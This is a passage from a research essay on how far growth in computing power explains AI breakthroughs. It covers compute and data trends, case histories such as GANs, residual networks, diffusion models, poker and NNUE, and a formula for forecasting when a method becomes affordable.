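| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Half of the 36 advances took no more compute than GPT-2's training, including nine that needed almost none. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half of the 36.

The growth doesn't show that later ideas needed more compute. The speed of the hardware researchers used rose 2.14-fold a year, while price-performance rose only about 1.3-fold, so their spending on hardware must have risen by roughly 65% a year. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not the idea requires them. The choice of innovations probably exaggerates the trend too. Five of the eight from 2024 are DeepSeek's own, which it could test in large models. One of those five is a test of an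 idea that OpenAI researchers published in 2022.

The Transformer needed comparatively little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper used about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. That is 85 times AlexNet's training compute, but $20,000 worth of AlexNet's graphics cards could have done the same arithmetic in 23 days in 2012. Limited memory and slow connections would have made this take longer, though probably not longer than a university group could manage. By this measure, the compute for the Transformer was available about five years before anyone used it.

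Only 7 of the 36 innovations came from academic groups, although many needed little enough compute for such groups to have developed them. The low number may partly reflect the choice of models, since companies are more likely to adopt and cite their own work.

### The rest of the research budget

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea, and later tests at larger scale. Company spending gives some idea of how much is missing. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Over 12-month periods ending in 2025, Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million, according to their stock-market listing documents.

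The companies didn't report what their final runs cost. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the compute for each released model and converted it to dollars. They assumed, for example, that chips ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed during pre-training and rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%.

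Barnett's figures show that published papers account for little of the compute used in AI R&D. The experiments behind all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run used. If DeepSeek, like Z.ai, used about an eighth of its R&D compute for final runs, the rest of its R&D used about seven times as much compute as those runs.

The two findings are compatible, because a company uses compute on the ideas that fail as well as the one that works. Suppose it tests 50 ideas at 10^20 FLOP each, repeats the ten best at 10^22 FLOP each, and keeps one. This takes 1.05×10^23 FLOP in total, but a paper on the successful idea would report only about 10^22. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Distinguishing a good idea from the others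 may therefore take much more compute than finding it.

Some of the remaining compute goes to generating training data and to training models that the company never releases, rather than to testing ideas.

If testing ideas is the main expense, companies that copy the leaders should be able to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

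The missing experiments greatly affect feasible dates. If finding the Transformer took ten times as much compute as the paper reports, the group with $20,000 of hardware would have had to wait until about 2016, shortening the lag from five years to one. This assumes the rate used for AlexNet, a tenfold gain in compute per dollar every four years. Nobody has published the real multiple for the Transformer, and the company-wide shares are a poor substitute.

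### Computing power in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures how closely performance has followed compute over decades in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Straight lines relating performance to the logarithm of compute accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, the range cited earlier.

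The last column of the table gives the result of a second test, which compared the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in compute.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained | Variation explained when comparing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 37% |
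| Temperature forecast, 6 days ahead | 0.36°F less error | 76% | 0.4% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

The protein figures are based on only five systems, so neither percentage means much. For oil, Thompson and colleagues first removed the trend over time, because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

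The second test matters because two quantities that both rise steadily will always seem closely related. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo a year, while the compute they used grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Even if compute had contributed nothing and better ideas had produced all the progress at the same steady pace, the fitted line would show a gain of about 270 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute and explain nearly all the variation. The actual estimate was 242 Elo, so the historical trend alone isn't enough to determine how much compute contributed.

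Comparing changes removes most of this problem, and the explained shares drop sharply everywhere except in protein folding. But Thompson and colleagues point out that this is a harsh test, because developers may need years to make full use of new hardware. Noise in individual results also makes up a larger part of a change than of a long-run trend. Compute can therefore have a substantial effect even when the explained share is low. In Go, ten times the compute still brought 209 Elo in the second test, nearly as much as in the first. For chess, the estimate fell to 93 Elo, but the comparison is doubtful because the first test used 31 observations and the second used 82.

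To support their claim that compute caused the progress, Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on experiments by engineers in these fields. The US weather service, for example, tests whether running its computers for longer improves a forecast. Such experiments show that more compute helps, but the effect of compute alone can be much smaller than the historical trend suggests.

The developers of Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project that borrows computing time from volunteers, gave the same method more and more compute. The paper's regression table shows that each tenfold increase added between 0.3 and 0.8 points out of 100, depending on how hard the protein was. (The text gives 3% to 8%, apparently a misreading of the table's decimals.) Across the five protein-folding systems in the historical record, the gain was 6.7 points. Most of that gain must have come from better methods that used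 the extra compute well. Thompson and colleagues allow for this, crediting computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

If progress needs both new methods and more compute, the shares can't show which came first. In Go, the cost of the hardware that programs used peaked twice, in 2008 and 2016. At the first peak, a new method led developers to use more compute. Programmers had already invented Monte Carlo tree search when the developers of a program called MoGo adopted it and moved to supercomputers.

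### Delays from dataset to breakthrough

Wissner-Gross (2016), in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compared the age of the algorithm with the age of the data in six publicised successes.

| Success | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | 17 | 0 |
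| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games (2015) | 23 | 2 |

On average, the advances came about 18 years after the algorithm and less than three years after the dataset. Wissner-Gross suggested that data had often been the limiting factor, and that suitable algorithms had already been published.

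Much of the gap comes from how he chose the dates. Nearly every method builds on much older ones, while a new system usually trains on recent data. He dates GoogLeNet's algorithm to the convolutional networks of 1989, but he dates Watson's data to an update made a year before its win. AlexNet's algorithm was 23 years old in 2012 if dated to those same networks, but less than a year old if dated by its newest important part, dropout.

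Some of the short delays are also hard to avoid, because nobody could do well on ImageNet before it existed, and a new test attracts researchers. And it isn't clear that data limited every success on the list. Deep Blue used a database of 700,000 games, but much of its strength came from fast search on special chips.

The main weakness of Wissner-Gross's comparison is that it doesn't measure the delay between hardware becoming available and the breakthrough. Breakthrough systems tend to run on recent hardware, so that delay would probably have been short too. Because both the data and the hardware were new in all six of the chosen successes, the comparison can't separate their effects. It also leaves out datasets that led to no breakthrough.

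Morris (2025), in *There are no new ideas in AI*, makes a similar argument, linking each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, Transformers from the text of the web, chatbots from people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models from verifiers such as calculators and compilers. He thinks other network designs might have done as well as Transformers on the same data, and cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different design until it roughly matched an early Transformer model.

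But two of his four sources had been around for a long time. Compilers are decades older than reasoning models, and the web held plenty of text well before 2017. A source that was already there can't explain the date of a breakthrough, so something else must have made it usable. For reasoning models, that was most likely a good enough base model. ImageNet fits his argument much better, because it was only three years old when AlexNet won.

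### Better data in recent language models

The case for data is stronger for the steady improvement of language models than for sudden breakthroughs. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and contains much more text written to teach the skills that tests measure. He also estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell data to AI companies, each have annual revenue of around $1 billion.

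Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and his comparison doesn't rule out other causes. Training a model of a given size on more text also takes more compute. And if developers choose data that resembles the tests, scores will rise faster than general ability. For a cleaner experiment, he proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe (the network design, optimiser and training settings) and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was that of OLMo-2, an open model. Each run used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and they adjusted the size of each model to suit its compute. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly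 multiple-choice questions.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New data, same recipe | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| New recipe, same data | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The gain from data was therefore about three times the gain from recipes. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because fixed effects for each recipe and each text collection, added together, account for 88% of the variation in test scores. However, independent compute savings should multiply to 44 (12.0 times 3.7), which is about three times the measured combined gain. With the new data already in place, the new recipe cut the compute needed by only about another 20%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also reports experiments in which separate improvements were worth less in combination.

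The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions about ordinary English. Tests of programming would probably have favoured different data. For some newer collections, developers also trained filters to pick text that improves test scores, so part of the twelvefold gain may come from a closer match to the tests.

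At larger scales, the balance could change in either direction. Patel and Han's largest runs used a quarter of the compute in the Transformer paper. They think small models benefit most from careful filtering because such models have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. On the other hand, several changes to the recipe mainly keep very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so little or none of their benefit shows up in a comparison at 10^19 FLOP. The experiment also leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because every recipe from GPT-2 onwards uses a Transformer. That switch accounts for most of the scale-dependent gain in *On the Origin*.

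Within these limits, the experiment is better evidence than the lists of breakthroughs, because it changes the data while holding compute and the training recipe fixed. It shows that language models could have improved a good deal between 2019 and 2025 without more training compute. Much of the text came from the same collection of web pages, Common Crawl, so developers gained largely by learning which text to keep. A forecaster who tracked only chips and budgets would have missed this improvement.

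Better data can also depend on compute that goes uncounted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Counts can miss compute in the same way when a model learns from text written by larger models, like the text that helped Llama at Countdown.

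## Breakthroughs that the arrival of compute explains poorly

The claim that available compute is nearly sufficient for a breakthrough fails if methods often go undiscovered for years after researchers can afford the compute for them. A breakthrough fairly counts against the claim if an ordinary research group could have paid for its first convincing demonstration at least five years earlier, and the other inputs, such as data and earlier methods, already existed by then.

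An "ordinary group" also needs a definition. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), from the University of Oxford, describes networks that took two to three weeks to train on four Nvidia Titan Black cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts one such run at roughly 10^19 FLOP, near the top of its range for most results from 2012 to 2014. If a group's budget stays the same and the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, the group can first afford a run of C FLOP in about

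2014 + 4·log10(C/10^19).

For AlexNet this gives 2009, when a desktop computer could first have trained it in a month. Assuming such a small budget shortens the lags, which favours the compute explanation.

### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator network estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained the two against each other on

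E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E is an average, D is the discriminator's estimate, x is a real image and G(z) is the image generated from random numbers z. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. In theory, the process ends when the fakes match the data so well that the discriminator can only answer ½.

In practice, training can stall at the start. If the discriminator gives a crude fake a 1% chance of being real, the generator gets almost no information about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which makes the correction 99 times stronger in this example and needs no extra compute.

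OpenAI estimates that GANs took less than 5×10^17 FLOP, so an ordinary group would have had enough compute to train them by 2009. The datasets existed by then too, but some of the methods and software were newer. ReLUs date from 2009–2010, and Theano, which calculates gradients automatically, from 2010. One of Theano's developers rushed out a feature for the GAN project. The networks also used dropout, from 2012, and maxout units, from 2013, though GANs could probably have worked without them. GANs appeared in 2014, so the lag is four years if counted from 2010, when both ReLUs and Theano were available.

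The 2014 results weren't a clear win either. GANs scored higher than the best rival for handwritten digits (225 to 214) but lower than the best rival for faces (2,057 to 2,110). Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this scoring method had high variance and didn't claim that their images were better than those of existing methods.

The variational autoencoder, another image generator, came out six months earlier and is harder to explain by the arrival of compute. OpenAI estimates that training it took under 5×10^14 FLOP, about a thousandth of AlexNet's training compute. In 2000, the Bunyip cluster running at its usual speed could have done that much arithmetic in under an hour. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) traces the general approach to a 1995 algorithm and says that it "remained largely unexplored for nearly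 two decades". The specific technique was new in 2013, but few people had been looking for it.

### Very deep networks

By 2015 the best image-recognition networks had 16 to 30 layers, and adding many more made them worse. This was odd, because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input on unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, showed that training fails to find this solution. They made it easy to find by adding each block's input to its output:

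y = F(x) + x.

If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. The table shows how often the network's first guess was wrong on ImageNet.

| Depth | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections add no parameters and almost no arithmetic. Training plain networks for three times as long didn't fix the higher training error of the deeper ones, so a group with more compute couldn't have solved the problem simply by training longer. But the connections hardly affected accuracy at 18 layers, so a group that trained only shallow networks might have dismissed them.

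Deep networks can be trained with little compute, though. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) used two GPUs to train networks with very narrow layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 tiny training photographs released in 2009. With residual connections, the error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56, while the error of plain networks rose with depth. Judging by the layer sizes, the 56-layer run took about 6×10^15 FLOP. An ordinary group could have afforded that in about 2001, before the dataset existed. If we count from the dataset's release, the lag is six years.

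These networks also relied on batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced earlier in 2015. It rescales each unit's outputs so that they have a similar average and spread in every batch of training images, which makes deep networks much easier to train. Residual connections therefore appeared within a year of the last thing they needed. But batch normalisation needed neither new data nor unusual hardware, so neither explains why it arrived when it did. Taken together, the two methods count against the claim that breakthroughs arrive when the compute for them becomes available.

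Researchers had lacked two ideas and, before AlexNet, much interest in networks this deep. Textbooks of the 1990s already described connections that skip layers. Another group published "highway networks", which control such connections with adjustable gates, at about the same time as He and colleagues. Several groups were evidently working on depth by then, but recent successes with deep networks explain this better than cheaper computing does. According to OpenAI, even the 152-layer network used about as much training compute as the Oxford network of the year before.

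### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015 and tested it on simple patterns, handwritten digits and small photographs. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that such models could produce high-quality images. (This is Jonathan Ho, not the Anson Ho who studied algorithmic progress.)

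Their training procedure mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε to give

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε,

where t runs from 1 to 1,000 and ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows. By the last step, the original image contributes less than 1% of its initial strength. A network sees x_t and t and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it 1,000 times.

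The next table compares systems on CIFAR-10 by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| System | FID |
|---|---|
| NCSN, an earlier noise-removal method | 25.32 |
| SNGAN, a GAN | 21.7 |
| StyleGAN2 + ADA, the best GAN in the comparison | 3.26 |
| Diffusion, predicting the average of the next, less noisy image | 13.22 |
| Diffusion, predicting the noise | 13.51 |
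| Diffusion, predicting the noise, with a simplified training objective | 3.17 |

The theory behind diffusion models gives each noise level a weight in training. The simplified objective drops these weights, so training puts less emphasis on images that are already almost clean. That change alone cut FID (lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17, but the versions trained with the full objective also beat the older GAN. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had used simple multilayer networks in 2015, while Ho, Jain and Abbeel used a modern image network with residual blocks and attention, so a better network probably accounts for much of the progress between the two.

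The CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours to train on a machine comparable to eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. If the hardware ran at a third of its peak speed, training used between 5×10^18 and 1.3×10^19 FLOP. The Oxford group's four cards could have trained it in one to three weeks, so enough compute was available by 2013 or 2014. The lag, counted from the 2015 proposal, is about five years. It is shorter if the model needed attention, which became common in image networks only after 2017. The experiments don't show whether it did.

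*Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a 2021 follow-up, reports that the image quality of diffusion models improved smoothly with model size and training compute. This helps explain why companies later built very large image generators with diffusion models, but it doesn't explain the wait until 2020.

### Poker

A poker program can't see its opponents' cards and has to mix its actions so that they can't read its play. In 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta published counterfactual regret minimisation, which learns how to mix actions through self-play. At each decision, the program calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are 6 for calling, 2 for raising and −3 for folding, it calls 75%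 of the time and raises 25%. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the program's average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

Programs built on this idea beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which did the same in the six-player game. Its training took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the paper, quotes Brown and Sandholm's estimate that the training would cost about $144 at the rates for spare cloud capacity. During play, Pluribus needed only two ordinary processors.

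The same training would have cost about $2,600 in 2014 if computing became ten times cheaper every four years, or about $650 if that took 7.7 years. A group with $10,000 could therefore have afforded it by 2012 at the faster rate of decline, and before the 2007 algorithm existed at the slower rate. Counting from no earlier than 2007, when the algorithm appeared, the lag is 7 to 12 years. However, the server needed up to 512 gigabytes of memory, which would have been a serious expense early in that period.

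Pluribus plays against itself, so a lack of data didn't hold it back. Facebook AI, which developed it with Carnegie Mellon University, attributes its low cost to faster self-play and a new search that looks only a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the game. Researchers had also concentrated on two-player poker, where theory provides guarantees that don't extend to six players. In an interview for Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, Noam Brown said he didn't think anyone had expected it to be so cheap. If the leading experts didn't know how little compute the method needed, a forecaster could hardly have calculated when it would become feasible.

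### Shogi and chess

Neural networks evaluate board positions well but slowly, and a classical engine has to evaluate millions of positions a second. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu published a network fast enough for such engines in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network, known as NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), stores the results of its first layer and updates only the part that a move affects.

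In the version of the neural network that the chess engine Stockfish adopted in 2020, each piece other than the kings adds 256 numbers to a total for each side. With 30 such pieces, calculating both totals from scratch takes 15,360 additions. An ordinary move changes the square of only one piece, so updating the totals takes only 1,024 additions and subtractions. The later layers are small, and the whole network runs on an ordinary processor.

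An existing engine can produce the training data. If the network needs a billion positions and the engine searches 10,000 others to label each one, a modern four-core computer would take about 15 days to label them all at the speed in Hippke's tests. Home computers were about eight times slower in 2013, so ten of them would have taken 12 days. Training the network takes little compute by comparison.

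Older machines would also have benefited from NNUE during play. It gained Stockfish about 100 rating points even though it slowed the search considerably. By Hippke's figures, halving the speed lowers an engine's rating by about 35 points when it searches two million positions a move, and home computers could search that many in under 20 seconds by 1999. Their processors would have run the network less efficiently, so 1999 is too early a date for when they could have benefited, but 2013 looks safe. NNUE therefore lagged the compute it needed by at least five years in shogi and seven in chess.

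The main thing missing was the idea of updating the network with little computation. Chess programmers then took two more years to adopt a method that already worked in shogi, and a shortage of compute can't explain the delay. Nasu's paper was in Japanese, and most chess programmers probably didn't know about it.

### AlphaFold 2 and chain-of-thought prompting

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins, because positions that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. An attention network combines this evidence with estimates of which parts are near each other, then predicts the positions of the atoms. In late 2020 it won the field's main prediction contest by a wide margin.

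CSET's *AI and Compute* gives AlphaFold as an example of a famous breakthrough that used fairly modest computing power. AlphaFold 2 did use little compared with the largest language models, but it trained for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, or roughly 2.5×10^21 FLOP if the cores ran at a third of peak speed. By the formula above, an ordinary group couldn't have afforded that until about 2024.

Google had enough compute for AlphaFold 2 by 2016, when it trained a translation system that OpenAI estimates took about 7×10^21 FLOP. Even for Google, the lag is only four years, or three if we count from the Transformer, which made attention central to network design. AlphaFold 2 also depended on about 170,000 known protein structures, which biologists had collected over decades, and on huge databases of sequences. Fewer structures and sequences were available in 2015, though it is hard to say how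 much that would have mattered.

Chain-of-thought prompting seems to take even less compute, because it needs no training. The user shows a language model a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model reasons in the same way about a new problem. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the method in January 2022. It greatly improved results on school maths problems, but mainly in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that led to wrong answers.

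The compute therefore went into training the base model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first widely available model that was large enough, and training it took about 3×10^23 FLOP. An ordinary group couldn't have trained such a model in 2022 and still can't, but it could pay OpenAI to use one. The method appeared less than two years after GPT-3, as near-sufficiency predicts.

### The lags compared

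| Method | Demonstration | Compute affordable from | Lag once other inputs existed | Mainly missing | Counts against the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANs | 2014 | 2009 or earlier | About 4 years | Idea | Narrowly no |
| Batch normalisation and residual connections | 2015 | About 2001 | 6 years | Ideas, interest in depth | Yes |
| Diffusion models | 2020 | 2013–2014 | About 5 years | Network design, training objective | Barely |
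| Regret minimisation in six-player poker | 2019 | 2012 or earlier | 7–12 years | Search method, interest in six-player games | Yes |
| NNUE | 2018 (shogi) | 2013 or earlier | At least 5 years | Idea | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | About 2024 (2016 for Google) | None (3 years for Google) | Compute, network design | No |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | 2020, through access to GPT-3 | Under 2 years | Large base model | No |

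These cases show that delays of more than five years happen in quite different fields. They are on the list because they seemed to need little compute, so the share that count against the claim can't be used to estimate how common such delays are.

### The cost of earlier experiments

The trial-and-error objection also applies to these low-compute demonstrations. If discovering a method took ten times as much compute as demonstrating it, each method would have become feasible four years later, and the lag would shrink to two or three years for diffusion models and about one year for GANs.

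We can check how much trial and error an ordinary group could have done five years before each demonstration. In 2010, three weeks on its hardware would have covered about 160 of the 56-layer runs on CIFAR-10. That leaves plenty of room for failed ideas, so this objection does not hold for very deep networks. In 2015, however, three weeks would have covered only one to three diffusion runs. Ho, Jain and Abbeel could fit more than 40 runs into the same time on their machine in 2020, and their comparison of training objectives alone took several runs.

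Poker is harder to judge. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus, the two-player program that Brown and Sandholm built before Pluribus, used around 15 million core hours to develop its strategies, about 1,200 times as many as Pluribus. At the same price per core hour as Pluribus, that would cost about $174,000. If Brown and Sandholm could build Pluribus only because of what they had learned from Libratus, an ordinary group couldn't have built Pluribus by 2014.

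But Libratus's high cost doesn't show that researchers had to spend that much to learn its lessons. They can test new poker algorithms on miniature versions of the game, and at 2014 prices $10,000 would have paid for between 4 and 15 full Pluribus runs. Barnett similarly says of the innovations in his catalogue that researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and abandoned weak ideas sooner. Poker probably remains a case where the breakthrough came after the compute was available, though with a shorter lag than the cost of the final run suggests.

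NNUE is a better example of a breakthrough that the arrival of compute explains poorly, because once an engine has labelled the positions, programmers can reuse them to train any number of small networks. The labels had to come from a strong engine, which had taken a great deal of computing to develop, but such engines existed by 2013.

Another defence is MIT FutureTech's argument that compute creates interest. Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on GANs began by pointing to the success of recognition networks, and He and colleagues' work on residual networks built directly on it. If AlexNet drew people to deep networks, and cheaper GPUs made AlexNet possible, then GANs and residual networks also owe something to compute. GANs came only two years after AlexNet, and residual networks three. NNUE may similarly owe something to AlphaZero, which had beaten the best shogi and chess engines a few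 months before Nasu's paper on NNUE.

This reasonably explains why those people worked on those problems when they did. But it preserves the claim that compute is nearly sufficient for a breakthrough only by adding a delay of unknown length, during which researchers had enough compute for a method but nobody wanted it. A forecaster in 2010 who knew the price of GPUs wouldn't have known when the interest would come. The explanation also fails for Pluribus, which used no neural networks and gained little from the enthusiasm for them.

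The price of a single run can't account for the five-year wait for diffusion models, but cheaper runs gave researchers many more chances to get the network and the training objective right. Diffusion models therefore fit the idea that growing compute makes a discovery gradually more likely. The availability of compute still explains very deep networks, poker and NNUE poorly, even when we allow for failed experiments.

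## How to forecast a benchmark jump from input trends

The case histories started from methods that had already succeeded and worked back to the year in which researchers could first have afforded them. A forecaster has to do the same calculation forwards, before anyone knows the enabling compute. This takes five steps:

1. Name a candidate method and a benchmark on which it might overtake its rivals.
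2. Estimate the method's enabling compute from small-scale results.
3. Project how much compute a serious research group will be able to afford each year.
4. Find the year in which affordable compute reaches the enabling compute.
5. State how wrong each estimate could be and how far that would move the date.

### The feasible-date formula

Suppose a group can afford C0 of compute now, and this amount grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it can afford C0·g^t. Setting this equal to the enabling compute C* and solving for t gives

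t = ln(C*/C0) / ln(g).

If a method needs 100 times the compute a group can afford now, and the group's budget stays the same, the group has to wait for cheaper chips. If price-performance grows 1.3-fold a year, the rate in Barnett's catalogue, the wait is ln(100)/ln(1.3), or 17.6 years. If the group's compute instead grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate for the training compute of notable models, the wait is 3.3 years, and most of the difference comes from rising budgets.

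| Compute needed, relative to now | Wait at 1.3-fold a year | Wait at 1.49-fold (recent AI chips) | Wait at 4.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.8 years | 5.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 times | 17.6 years | 11.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 26.3 years | 17.3 years | 4.9 years |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the enabling compute therefore moves the forecast date by 8.8 years at the slowest growth rate and by 1.6 years at the fastest, however far away the threshold is. Errors in the growth rate matter more for distant thresholds. If compute grows threefold a year instead of 4.1-fold, the wait for a tenfold increase lengthens by about six months, and the wait for a thousandfold increase by 17 months.

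The fast rate also depends on investors continuing to spend more. Suppose compute grows 4.1-fold a year for two more years, then budgets stop rising and only price-performance improves, at 1.3-fold a year. A hundredfold increase then takes 8.8 years instead of 3.3. In Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), investment responds to what AI earns, while adjustment costs and energy limits slow the growth of computing capacity.

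C* and C0 must measure the same thing. A forecaster who compares the final run a method needs with a company's whole R&D budget could easily make a tenfold error, since final runs take only 10% to 23% of that budget. The formula gives only the date when the method becomes feasible, and the breakthrough follows after a lag, which ranged from zero to more than seven years in the earlier cases. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, not knowing the lag can throw the forecast off by more than a tenfold error in the threshold would.

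### From small runs to a threshold

When a new method competes with an old one, the enabling compute is somewhat more than the amount at which their scaling laws cross. These laws extrapolate well when the training recipe is known. *Skaling* (2026) tested this by fitting a law to low-compute language-model runs and using it to predict the results of 112 high-compute runs. The average error was 0.6%, about a quarter of the error from the usual form of the Chinchilla law.

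Even errors this small can matter, because the curves of two methods are often nearly parallel. In the invented case with exponents of 0.05 and 0.07, the ratio of the two methods' errors above the floor changes only as the 0.02 power of compute. Misjudging that ratio by 0.6% therefore shifts the compute at which the curves cross by a factor of 1.006^50, or 1.35. Misjudging it by 3.5%, about how far off the Chinchilla law was for runs with a near-optimal balance of parameters and text, shifts the crossing by a factor of 5.6. That moves the crossing date by 1.2 years if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and by 6.6 years if it grows 1.3-fold.

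A forecaster can't predict a benchmark score from the crossing alone, because the same small cut in error can raise the score a lot or hardly at all.

### Predicting scores from other scores

A test score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line is a poor way to extend it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), David Owen found in 2024 that the most accurate link between scale and test scores was the logistic function,

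σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near 1.

Training compute is also a poor guide across companies, because some get much better models than others from the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a measure of model quality. They collected the scores of 77 published base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three numbers per model, which they read roughly as general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97% of the variation. Their law has two parts:

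score = σ(β·S + α), and S = θ·log(C) + ν.

S is a model's three numbers and C is its training compute. The constants α and β are specific to the benchmark being predicted, while θ and ν are specific to the model family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability.

To test the law, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4×10^22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. Its predictions were much more accurate than those of laws that used compute or model size directly, including on tasks that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly with scale. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. Most predictions were reasonably accurate, but those for maths problems solved without written reasoning were somewhat off.

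Two of these formulas come close to showing how to estimate a method's enabling compute. They predict scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with and without chain-of-thought prompting:

- without: σ(1.09·x − 4.77)
- with: σ(2.04·x − 5.53)

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOP, for a model as efficient as Llama 2. The last column of the table is calculated from the two curves.

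| Training compute (FLOP) | Score without | Score with | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3×10^21 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 8.4×10^22 (Llama 2 7B) | 6% | 17% | about 10 |
| 8.4×10^23 (Llama 2 70B) | 17% | 61% | about 70 |

The curves cross at about 6×10^21 FLOP, but both scores are so low there that nobody would notice. A clear win requires about ten times that compute. The gain of 70 is the least certain figure, because it requires extending the first curve far beyond Llama 2. These formulas date from two years after the method's publication, when there were plenty of models to fit them to.

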